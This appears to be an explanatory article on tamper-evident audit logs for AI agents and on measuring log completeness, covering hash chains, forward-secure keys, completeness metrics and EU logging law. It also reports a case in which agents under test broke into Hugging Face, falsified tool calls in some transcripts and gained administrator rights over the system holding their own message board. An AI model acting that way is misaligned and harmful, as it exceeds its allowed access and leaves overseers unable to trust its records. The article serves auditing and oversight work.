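# Tamper-evident audit logs for AI systems and how to measure their completeness

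## What an AI system's audit log is and who has to trust it

An audit log is a record of a system's actions, kept so that other people can check them later. Each entry describes one event. Banks and hospitals have kept such logs of their computer systems for decades. The logs have become more important now that AI systems send messages, move money and change files on their own, because often nobody watches these actions and the log is the main account of them. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, which means that later changes to it can be detected. Completeness, or whether the log contains every action, is a separate property and is harder to establish.

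*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) presents a constructed teaching case of the kind of dispute such a log has to settle. A firm uses an AI agent to summarise the documents in a folder and email them out, and it states that a person approves every external email. On 6 March 2026 the agent emails an attachment to a press address. Suppose the client concerned finds out in September and complains. Nobody remembers that afternoon, and an auditor who was not there receives the agent's log. Its entry for the email records the recipient, the time, a fingerprint of the attachment and a note that a user called Alvarez confirmed the sending in the agent's chat window.

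The note that looks like an approval comes from the agent's own log. Zhao and colleagues give the auditor two further records. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logged the delivery. The authorization server, which issues permissions, holds no permission that covers it. Those two records disprove the firm's statement. With only the agent's log, the auditor would have had to trust the recorded confirmation and could not have known whether other emails had been sent without being logged. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most agent systems now in use are in roughly this position, because after a complaint nobody can establish with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible.

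### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. To request an action, the model emits a tool call, which *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) defines as a single structured invocation consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. For a refund, that might be `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. The harness parses the call, passes it to the program that does the work, and puts the result into the model's context, the text the model reads before its next step. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Because the call has a fixed structure, software can log and replay it.

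A log entry for one call can be short. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) records an event type, an identifier and a time, and links the call to the session, the agent's plan and the permission it used. An investigator could use such entries to list every call that relied on a given permission.

Approval comes between the call and its execution, and it can take two easily confused forms. The harness may pause and ask the user to click a button, in which case it also records the click. Or, after a person approves, a separate authorization server may issue a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The policy in the teaching case requires the server's permission. The records for another email, two days earlier, are consistent. The server logged Alvarez's approval at 10:02:11, the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, and all three records show the same recipient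 and attachment.

### Who can write an entry

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and sorts methods of capturing events into two kinds. Some loggers run inside the agent's software, while others intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a tool, a gateway or the operating system, and need no access to the agent's internals. In practice, at least five components can write a log entry, and each has access to different information.

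| Writer | What it can record | What it misses | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, context, tool calls, results, confirmations | What a program does after the harness has started it | The operator |
| Gateway between agent and tools | Each request that passes, with its arguments, and the reply | Actions that take another route | The operator or a contractor |
| Operating system | Processes, file changes, network connections | The purpose of an action; its effects on other machines | The operator or a cloud host |
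| Service acted upon | The effect itself: a delivered email, a paid refund | The instructions that led to it | Another company or department |
| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies, including proposed tool calls | Whether the harness carried a call out | The provider |

The harness can record the most detail, and most agent logs start there. The logger in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores the complete context before each model call, the exact request to the provider, every tool call and every file change in the agent's workspace. It is hidden from the agent. Commercial products also write their own records. *SCARVA* (2026), a system for analysing software supply chains, runs on both Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. It collects tool calls from a central log store for Codex and from a file for Claude Code. A log that covers both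 products therefore depends on two collection paths that can fail separately.

A harness log is hard to trust because it comes from the system being audited, and an agent with enough access may be able to tamper with it. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) therefore takes all its evidence from channels that the agents can neither manipulate nor anticipate, and adds snapshots of the environment before and after each run. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, also calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems.

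A second record's independence depends on whom the auditor doubts. Zhao and colleagues treat the mail gateway's log as the independent record because the agent does not write it, and this protects well against a faulty or dishonest agent. But the firm's IT department exports that log, and another team at the firm exports the permissions. If the auditor suspects the firm itself, all three records come from the suspect, and the auditor would need a record from outside the firm, such as one from the recipient's mail server.

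Outside records also have weaknesses. A service's log shows which credential made a request, but several agents may share that credential. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents an identity of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with each other. If a firm's agents share a key, the payment company's log can prove that a refund went out without showing which agent sent it. The model name a customer requests may also not refer to a stable model, so *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both the name requested and the name the provider reports. Nian and colleagues point out that when several companies take part, possibly none of them holds the whole trace.

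### Who gains from a false or missing entry

The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, usually holds the log and has the most obvious motive to tamper with it. Omitting an entry can hide an email that broke the firm's policy, and adding a false confirmation can shift the blame from the firm's software to Alvarez. But a firm whose agent behaved properly needs a record that a hostile reader will believe, so an honest operator has a reason to give up some control over the log.

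If the company that supplies the logging software also sells the harness, it would prefer that the log not show the harness paying the same refund twice by mistake. Alvarez would be better off if a real confirmation disappeared. The injured third party can also gain from a missing entry, because a customer who has received a refund can demand it again if no entry shows the payment. An auditor whom the operator pays finishes sooner if the log contains nothing to investigate. The regulator depends on other people's records, even where the law requires logging, and a regulator that has already cleared a system has some reason to prefer a log that shows no problems.

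Most gaps probably have more mundane causes, such as a full disk or a process that crashes before writing its last lines. In the case Zhao and colleagues constructed, a storage migration destroys an hour of the authorization server's log, and nobody can then determine whether one of the emails was authorized. Privacy is a legitimate reason to leave things out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a complete log may contain the full task, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a target for thieves.

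Honest loss and deliberate omission look the same in the log, since in both cases there is no entry. They differ in which entries go. A crash takes whatever was in memory at the time, while a person with something to hide takes the entry that matters. So a log that lost 2% of its entries to crashes may still give a fair picture of an agent's habits, and a log that lacks one entry in a million may be useless for the one dispute anybody cares about. (Crashes are not perfectly random, either. They tend to come when a system is under strain, which may be just when something else went wrong.)

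### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data of any length. The same input always gives the same hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word `hello` into 64 characters beginning `2cf24dba`, and `Hello` into 64 characters beginning `185f8db3`. Changing a refund entry from 40 dollars to 400 also changes its hash, so anyone who kept the old hash can detect the edit by comparing the two.

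Hashes also let two records refer to the same file without containing it. The gateway in the teaching case computes the hash of each attachment it delivers. Since that hash matches the one in the agent's entry, the auditor can tell that both records refer to the same file.

The protection fails if the person who alters the entry can also replace its hash. An administrator with access to both can edit the amount, recompute the hash and store it, and the two will match. A digital signature makes this harder. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the entry's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this entry. An administrator without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an entry changed to 400 dollars.

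An operator that holds its own key can still change an old entry and sign the new version. Signatures on single entries also do not reveal deletions. A hash chain is meant to reveal them by including in each entry the fingerprint of the one before. A signature does not make an entry true. If the firm signs the entry of 6 March, the signature is valid whether or not Alvarez clicked anything.

### Integrity, occurrence and completeness

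Anyone who relies on a log therefore has to put three questions to it separately:

- **Integrity:** has anyone changed, removed or reordered entries since the system wrote them?
- **Occurrence:** did the event in each entry happen?
- **Completeness:** does every event in the stated scope and period have an entry with the required fields?

Zhao and colleagues take the terms "occurrence" and "completeness" from ISA 315, an international standard for financial auditing. Financial auditors test the two in opposite directions. They trace recorded sales from the ledger to the warehouse to check that each one took place, and trace shipments from the warehouse to the ledger to check that the firm recorded them all. For the email agent, the auditor checks occurrence by looking at the gateway for each delivery in the agent's log. To check completeness, the auditor looks in the agent's log for each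 delivery at the gateway, and only this check can find an email missing from the log.

Passing one test is no evidence of passing another. The firm could seal its March log correctly after leaving out one email. It could also log every email but record that someone approved one of them when no one had.

Completeness matters to both the accuser and the firm. Under Zhao and colleagues' rules, one authenticated email that broke the policy is enough to contradict the claim that every email complied, however many other records are missing. But the violation of 6 March is a permission that the server does not hold, so it counts only if the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued that permission. Supporting the firm's claim requires evidence that the records captured every email in scope and a finding that each one complied. If the evidence neither contradicts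 nor supports the claim, the auditor gives the verdict "undecidable" and names the missing record.

### A real case: the records METR received

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices to form their own view of the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the records behind it with unusual openness. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it wrote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

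The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request it. OpenAI mainly supplied transcripts of individual agents' runs and a copy of a message board the agents had used to communicate. The first transcripts, about 285 of them, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. To test them against the board, METR drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but it could locate the author of only three of those among the transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised that to six, and when the company repeated the test on a larger sample, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI withheld the rest on purpose, and METR calls the company very forthcoming. Without the board, an outsider would have had a hard time finding out that the transcripts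 covered only a minority of the activity.

OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied the 1,196 transcripts from the relevant week that contained the board's address, which brought METR's total to about 1,300. METR sampled another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent or an agent's script, but not to a specific action. METR concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, that figure is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. It also covers only the main board, and the agents communicated elsewhere too. The losses METR could explain were accidental, because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased some activity and some transcripts ended early.

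The records also had problems of occurrence and integrity. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not exclude subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster running the software that held it. METR thought a material alteration was unlikely but could not rule it out.

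OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's own reconstruction. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Agreement between this report and METR's would be weak evidence that the records were complete, because METR's data also came from OpenAI. Message tracing could expose a missing action if it had left a message on the board. For other actions, METR had OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, and had noticed no sign of redaction itself.

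## Deciding what a complete log must contain

A completeness figure is a fraction, and most disputes about it concern the denominator. METR's "bit over 90%", for instance, was a fraction of the activity on one message board. The proper denominator is the reference population, which is every event the log should contain. An operator who counts only events already in the log will always get 100%.

The operator and the auditor therefore need to write down the reference population before anyone counts. Suppose a check finds 40 external messages without a log entry, all sent as calendar invitations. The operator could then decide that an invitation is not an email, which would bring the completeness figure back to 100%. That exclusion may be sensible, but if the operator makes it after seeing the result, nobody can tell whether the aim was to improve the figure.

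A list fixed early may omit events that turn out to matter. ISO/IEC 24970, the draft international standard on AI system logging (ISO/IEC, 2025), acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. An event's relevance can also change later. Dating each version of the list deals with most of this problem. If the firm decides on 15 April that invitations matter, a new version of the list applies from that day and the March figure keeps its old denominator.

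### Scope, version and period

For the email agent in the teaching case, the reference population might be every email that version 2.4.1 sent to an address outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026. The operator would count each delivery as one event and require each entry to record the time, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the permission ID.

Small changes to that wording can change whether many events count. If the firm installed version 2.4.2 on 20 March, a March figure for the previous version covers only the first 19 days. The agent's version number may also be too narrow, because a firm can switch off an approval gate without changing it. Zhao and colleagues would check that a deployed agent is the documented one by comparing the identifiers of the model, the tool descriptions and each control, such as the approval gate, with those in force at the time.

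Whether an event falls within the period can depend on which component's clock is used. In the teaching case, the agent's log records one email at 10:02:14 and the gateway's log records it at 10:02:15. That difference doesn't matter in mid-morning, but at midnight on 31 March it would put the same email in March in one log and in April in the other. The simplest remedy is to choose one component's clock to settle such cases and to look a few minutes beyond each end of the period.

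Making a claim precise can also narrow its scope. The firm's public statement covered every external email, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their checkable version covers only emails with attachments. A thousand emails without attachments could be missing from the log without affecting the narrower claim.

### Which events belong in it

A log can be complete without recording everything that happens inside a model. Nian and colleagues count only "policy-relevant actions", such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegation. They leave the exact set to each deployment but define it independently of any particular policy. This is useful because a firm that logs only the actions its current policy covers will have no records to answer different questions later.

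Six classes of event cover most of what an auditor of an agent is likely to need.

| Class | What one event is | Where the count goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One request by the model, with its arguments | The entry may not show whether the call ran |
| External effect | One change outside the agent, such as a delivered email | One call can cause many effects or none |
| Approval | One person's decision on a specific request | Logs often keep the yes and drop the no |
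| Refusal | One request that the model declined or a policy check blocked | Nothing happened, so no other system has a record |
| Delegation | One task that an agent hands to another agent | The second agent's actions may sit in another log |
| Model update | One change of model, instructions, tools or controls | The model's provider may make the change, not the operator |

If a model declines a request in plain text, it emits no tool call, so a log of tool calls won't show the refusal. If the model emits the call and a policy check blocks it, the harness or gateway can record the attempt. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), provides the outcome "denied" for blocked calls. An auditor needs these entries to know how often an agent tried to do something forbidden. Counting external effects would not reveal that the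 entries were missing, because blocked calls have no external effects.

Delegation breaks the link between an action and its origin. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. Sharif's format has a separate delegation entry, which identifies the receiving agent and contains a hash of the task description. An auditor still needs the receiving agent's log to find out what that agent did, so the definition of the reference population must specify whether delegated work is in scope. Otsuka and colleagues say that no technical standard covers a delegation from start to finish.

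Model updates are rare, so a missing one barely changes a log's overall completeness. If a log holds 99,999 of 100,000 events and the missing one is a change of model, its completeness is 99.999%, but the auditor may be unable to tell which model sent which email. Sharif's format requires the version of the agent's software in every entry but makes the model's identifier optional. An operator can make missing model updates easier to notice by reporting completeness separately for each class of event. If two of three model updates are missing, the completeness for that class is 33%.

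### What counts as one event

Scripts cause the largest disagreements over counting. An agent can write a short program that reads a list of 25 customers and sends each of them a refund. The harness handles one tool call, while the payment company processes 25 refunds. A log with one entry for that call is complete if the unit is the call, but it may be missing 25 events if the unit is the refund.

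The script's text alone doesn't show an auditor who received money. The auditor would also need the customer list as it stood when the script ran and the payment company's response to each request. For most disputes, it is better to log each effect than each tool call, because customers complain about effects such as refunds. Logging effects requires more work from the operator, since some component has to monitor what the script does while it runs.

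Retries have a similar problem. Suppose the harness requests a refund, gets no response for thirty seconds and requests it again. It has made two attempts, and the payment company may have paid once or twice. A log that merges the attempts into one successful refund would hide any double payment. The ISO/IEC draft covers this case, at least for errors. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists retry attempts, fallbacks and recovery steps among the information the draft requires. It is safest to log each attempt, link the attempts with a shared identifier and count attempts and effects separately.

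Retries can also distort the numerator. If retries produce three entries for one refund and two other refunds have no entry, a program that divides the number of entries by the number of refunds will calculate 100% completeness. The numerator has to be the number of events that have at least one entry.

Sometimes an agent decides to act but the action is never carried out, because a person rejects the request or the process crashes first. Nian and colleagues describe an email that a policy check blocked. The agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second version. The log contained only the email that was sent, so the auditor could not tell whether the agent had worked around the policy. That log is complete if the reference population includes only completed actions. Anyone who cares about attempts has to list them as a separate class, which is practical only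 if the harness records a decision before carrying it out.

Even then, an absence of entries is ambiguous. A month with no rejections in the log could mean that nobody rejected anything or that nobody logged the rejections. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may have to mark the beginning and end of each phase explicitly, and they call this an open measurement problem. Logging every request for approval is an easy partial remedy, because a request with no recorded answer then stands out.

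Operators delete some entries on purpose, because a retention period has ended or a person has used the right to erasure under European data protection law. Sharif's format replaces an erased entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original identifier, time and type of action. An auditor can still count erased tool calls but cannot reconstruct them. The tombstone also sets the outcome to "success" whatever it was before, so an erased refusal is no longer counted as a refusal.

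A completeness figure needs the date it was computed, because entries may be legitimately deleted later. The log for March may have been complete in April and half empty by December. Leaving events whose entries were deleted out of the denominator would hide the loss, and counting them as ordinary gaps would make it look as if the operator had failed to log them. It is clearer to report them as a third group, separate from events that still have an entry and events that never had one.

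### Two formulas

Nian and colleagues turn these choices into two measures. Let $S_{rel}$ be the relevant actions, which is to say the reference population. For each action $s$, let $\hat{F}(s)$ be the set of fields about it that an auditor can recover from all the entries in the log together. The Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions for which the log holds at least one field:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{rel} : \hat{F}(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

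Record Fidelity concerns the quality of what is there. Let $S_{cov}$ be the covered actions, those that the numerator of ACR counts, and let $F_{obs}(s)$ be the smallest set of fields that an auditor needs to reconstruct the effect of action $s$. Record Fidelity is the average share of those fields that the log preserves:

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat{F}(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

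ACR falls when actions are missing from the log, and RF falls when the recorded actions lack detail. A log that records only that the agent called some tool, without arguments, results or the caller's identity, can have an ACR of 1 and an RF near 0. If a log describes a tenth of the actions perfectly and omits the rest, its ACR is 0.1 and its RF is 1.

Both measures treat all actions alike, so a missing entry for a million-dollar payment counts the same as a missing entry for a file search. Invented entries do not lower ACR, because they describe no action in the reference population. If no relevant actions occurred, Nian and colleagues set ACR to 1 by convention. This is reasonable for an idle agent, but an operator who defines the relevant actions so narrowly that none occurred will also report 100%.

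RF averages only over covered actions, so an operator can raise it by deleting the worst entries. It also weights all required fields equally, although a missing recipient usually matters more than a missing time. And it counts a field as preserved even if its content is false.

### One log, three figures

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a month, 900 by direct tool call and 100 inside four scripts. The log has entries for 880 of the direct calls and all four scripts. It keeps the full arguments, which an auditor needs to reconstruct an action, for 660 of the actions with an entry.

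| What one counts | In the log | Should be in the log | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 880 + 4 = 884 | 900 + 4 = 904 | 97.8% |
| Actions with their own entry | 880 | 1,000 | 88% |
| Actions that an auditor can reconstruct | 660 | 1,000 | 66% |

All three figures are correct. The engineer who maintains the logger will want the 97.8%, which shows that the logger loses about one call in 45. An investigator who asks whether the agent paid a particular customer needs the 88%. To check the amounts against a policy, the investigator can use only the 660 actions behind the last figure. Readers learn very little from a firm's claim of "98% complete" if the firm doesn't name the unit. The 1,000 also has to come from a source other than the log.

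If reconstructing an action in the same log takes four fields (the time, tool, arguments and result) and the 220 weaker entries lack only the arguments, RF is (660 × 1 + 220 × 0.75) / 880, or 93.8%. That figure and the ACR of 88% both look good, but only 66% of actions can be reconstructed. Even the product of the two, 82.5%, is far too high, because RF counts an entry without arguments as three quarters of a complete one. If the operator deletes all 220 weaker entries, RF rises to 100% while ACR falls to 66%. RF should therefore be reported with ACR, and preferably also with the share of all relevant actions that have every required field.

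In the model that Nian and colleagues use, one entry can describe several actions. An operator could therefore also argue that each script's entry covers every action inside the script, because it gives at least the time of each one. All 100 actions would then count as covered, and ACR would rise from 88% to 98% with no change to the log. RF would fall to 86.7% because those actions have only one of the four fields, but a reader who sees only the ACR would miss this. The definition of the reference population should state the rule for what an entry covers, along with the unit.

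Which fields to require depends on the questions people will later ask. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could supply it, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. For example, a log of a million emails without recipients cannot show whether any of them went to the press.

To protect privacy, Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and keeps a hash of each tool call's parameters instead. An auditor who has only that hash generally cannot find out where an email went. Sharif lets operators keep the raw data in a separate store with its own access controls, so whether the parameters count as preserved depends on that store. If the store is lost, or its data is deleted before the log is, the log can still have an ACR of 100% even though nobody can reconstruct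 any of the actions.

### What the law and the draft standards require

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to log. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation. The article does not list those events for most systems.

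The EU AI Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the results, and the input data for searches that led to a match. It need not include the input for searches that found no match. A log that meets the minimum could therefore show whom the system wrongly identified but might not help identify the people it wrongly missed.

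Two further articles require organisations to keep the logs. Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep its automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). Article 19 ("Automatically Generated Logs" on artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the system's provider a similar duty. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so they may not cover a record that only an outside service controls.

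The six-month minimum for keeping log entries can be too short. If the email agent counted as high-risk, its operator could lawfully delete the 6 March entry on 6 September, perhaps before the client complained. Sharif recommends keeping logs from high-risk systems for twelve months, to allow time for audits and investigations.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many agents will never be covered, because the classification depends on their use. Sharif's draft dates from March, before the amendment,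 and gives August 2026 as the starting date. It also wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, so its checklist for compliance with the Act needs correcting.

Two draft standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. Its 2025 draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those the system logs, and to specify what happens when logging fails, for instance because the memory is full. An auditor could use that documentation as a first version of the reference population. The draft mentions checks that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering, but only as something that logging can include. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final-draft stage.

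The European counterpart, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went out for formal comment in May, and CEN listed it as under approval in September. The topics in VDE's summary include risk management to identify the right events, events for monitoring by deployers, and special provisions for biometric identification. The summary contains no target for the share of events that a log must capture.

The IETF drafts are closer to what someone building an agent needs. The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) is a working-group draft of September 2026 on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. Zhao and colleagues report that its audit section requires tamper-evident records with at least seven fields. These include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could contain all seven fields for every action and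 still be useless for the policy in the teaching case. AIMS lets each deployment set its own criteria for compliance, and a "must" in such a draft creates no legal duty.

Sharif's draft, an individual submission rather than a working-group document, comes closest to a rule on completeness. After a crash, the agent must insert an entry that documents the gap. The entry that closes a session should state how many entries the session contains, which would reveal whether any were later lost. Neither measure helps with an action the logger never recorded, and a gap entry need not state how many events were lost.

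None of these provisions defines a completeness measure or sets a threshold. If 66% of an operator's actions can be reconstructed, neither the operator nor a regulator can show whether that is enough. A single threshold for credit scoring, medical devices and office agents would be arbitrary, and it would encourage operators to choose a denominator that lets them pass. But a rule could require operators to report completeness for each class of event, with its reference population, without setting a minimum, which would at least let buyers and regulators compare systems.

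More logging of the same kind might not satisfy the law either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient where people and a high-risk system work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who does what, or from oversight that nobody properly exercises. A log could then capture every event on its list and still lack the events that explain the harm. The fault would lie in the reference population, so a completeness figure computed from the same list would not reveal it.

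### Completeness in process mining

"Completeness" has a different meaning in process mining, which reconstructs an organisation's processes from the event logs of its software. There, a log is complete if it contains every kind of behaviour the process can produce, or enough kinds for an algorithm to infer the rest.

The alpha algorithm, an early method in the field, relies on a precise version of this condition. If one step can directly follow another, the log must contain at least one case in which it does. Suppose a clerk can carry out five checks in any order. There are 120 possible orders but only 20 ways for one check to directly follow another, so a log can satisfy the condition without containing all 120 orders.

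A log can be complete in one sense but not the other. If a firm pays 500 refunds in a month, each by one of two routes, a log that has lost 250 of them may still show both routes. A process miner could call that log complete, but an auditor would be missing half the refunds. Conversely, a log with every event of that month is complete for the auditor, but if no manager rejected a refund, it doesn't show the process miner what follows a rejection. Statistical methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed can also be used to estimate how much of a process's behaviour a log doesn't show.

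The process miner's sense of "complete" is useful to an auditor who writes rules to flag unusual behaviour, because that auditor needs to know whether the log shows the full range of normal behaviour. But if a supplier advertises a log as "complete" in this sense, the buyer should still ask how many refunds the agent paid and how many of them the log contains.

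## Making changes to a log detectable

The basic tool for making a log tamper-evident is the hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a service that approves or denies an agent's tool calls and adds each decision to such a chain. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $h_i$ is its hash, then

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

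where $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose a refund agent has written five entries, and an employee who wants to hide an excessive refund changes entry 2 from 400 dollars to 40. (The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.)

| Entry | Content after the edit | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 1182 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
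| 2 | Refund 40 dollars | 9c07 | **d25e** |
| 3 | Email the customer | 51be | 51be |
| 4 | Look up order 1190 | e8d4 | e8d4 |
| 5 | Refund 25 dollars | 0b96 | 0b96 |

A verifier recomputes each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's stored hash. For entry 2, the verifier computes d25e, but the log has 9c07, which reveals the edit. If the employee also replaces 9c07 with d25e, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because the logger computed entry 3's hash from 9c07. Deleting entry 3 would make entry 4 fail for the same reason, and swapping two entries would also break the chain.

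In Sharif's format, each entry stores only the hash of the previous one. No hash covers the newest entry until another follows it, so an edit to that entry goes undetected unless the entry is also signed.

Agents often make several tool calls at once, but a chain puts their entries in a single order. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder that sends all entries through one writer and can tag entries for calls that ran concurrently. An intact chain shows the order in which the recorder wrote the entries, which may not be the order in which the events happened.

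### Rewriting the whole chain

The employee can also recompute the hashes of entries 3, 4 and 5, and the chain will then verify from start to finish. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can do this, and a laptop can recompute a million hashes in about a second. An unsigned chain that only the operator holds protects well against disk errors, but it provides almost no evidence that the operator is honest.

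One remedy is for someone else to keep a copy of the newest hash. The rewritten chain will end in a different hash, so a customer who noted 0b96 on the evening before the edit will know something changed. To convince anyone else, the customer also needs the operator's signature on 0b96, since otherwise the operator can say the customer made it up.

### Keys that the logger erases

Another remedy is to make the seal depend on a secret, such as the private key behind a signature on each entry. But the logging machine needs the key to sign, so an intruder who takes over the machine can usually get the key and re-sign the entire history. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a way to protect existing entries with little computation: the machine changes its key after every entry and destroys the old one. Cryptographers call this protection forward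 integrity.

An earlier version of the work, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the procedure in detail. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, $A_1$.
2. For entry $i$, the logging machine computes the chain hash $h_i$ and a tag $Z_i = \text{MAC}_{A_i}(h_i)$. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key.
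3. The logging machine computes the next key, $A_{i+1} = H(A_i)$, where $H$ is a hash function, and erases $A_i$.

Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 3. The machine then holds $A_4$, so the intruder can compute every later key, but cannot run the hash function backwards to get $A_3$. The intruder can edit entry 2 and recompute all the hashes, but cannot produce the matching tags. The trusted machine still has $A_1$, so it can derive $A_2$ and find that the tag on entry 2 is wrong. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) develops a more general theory of such evolving keys, with security proofs, and applies it to access logs on machines that intruders may break into.

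From entry 4 onwards, the intruder can write false entries with valid tags, because the machine has the current key. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect these entries. Entry 3 is also exposed if the intruder arrives before the machine has erased $A_3$. An investigator may be unable to tell from the log when the break-in happened, and would then have to date it from other evidence before deciding which entries to believe.

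The scheme assumes that the machine can permanently destroy old keys. A cloud server that takes hourly snapshots of its memory keeps copies of those keys, and an intruder who finds the nine o'clock snapshot can forge any entry made since then. The scheme also assumes that the attacker gains access only after logging has begun. An operator that intended to cheat from the start could have kept $A_1$, so evolving keys don't protect customers from such an operator.

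The trusted machine also has to check the tag on every entry. Schneier and Kelsey let a partly trusted verifier submit only the newest hash and tag to it, reasoning that a correct tag on the newest hash shows that all earlier entries are intact. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found a flaw in this. The intruder who arrived after entry 3 can edit entry 2, recompute the chain and use $A_5$ to give entry 5 a valid tag. The newest tag then passes the check, and only the tags on entries 2 and 3 are wrong.

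Most AI agents have a network connection, so the logging machine can use a simpler defence and send each entry to another machine as soon as it is written. Schneier and Kelsey consider their scheme interesting only where no connection is fast, reliable and secure enough for that. For a connected agent, evolving keys are mainly useful for entries that have not yet left the machine.

### Removing the newest entries

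Ma and Tsudik also describe the truncation attack, in which an intruder deletes the newest entries and leaves the rest alone. If entries 4 and 5 disappear from the five-entry chain, every remaining hash and tag is still correct. Intruders have good reason to delete the newest entries, which are the most likely to describe the break-in. Crashes can have the same effect. Shaw points out that a database that loses its last few seconds of writes can restart with a shorter chain that still verifies.

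Schneier and Kelsey offered a partial solution. Their logging machine ends each log with a closing entry and then destroys the key. If an intruder breaks in after entry 5 and cuts the log back to entry 3, they cannot forge a closing entry in fourth place because the key it needs, $A_4$, no longer exists. Once the log should have ended, a missing closing entry is therefore evidence of tampering, although a crash could also explain it. While the log is still open, the trusted machine does not know how many entries to expect.

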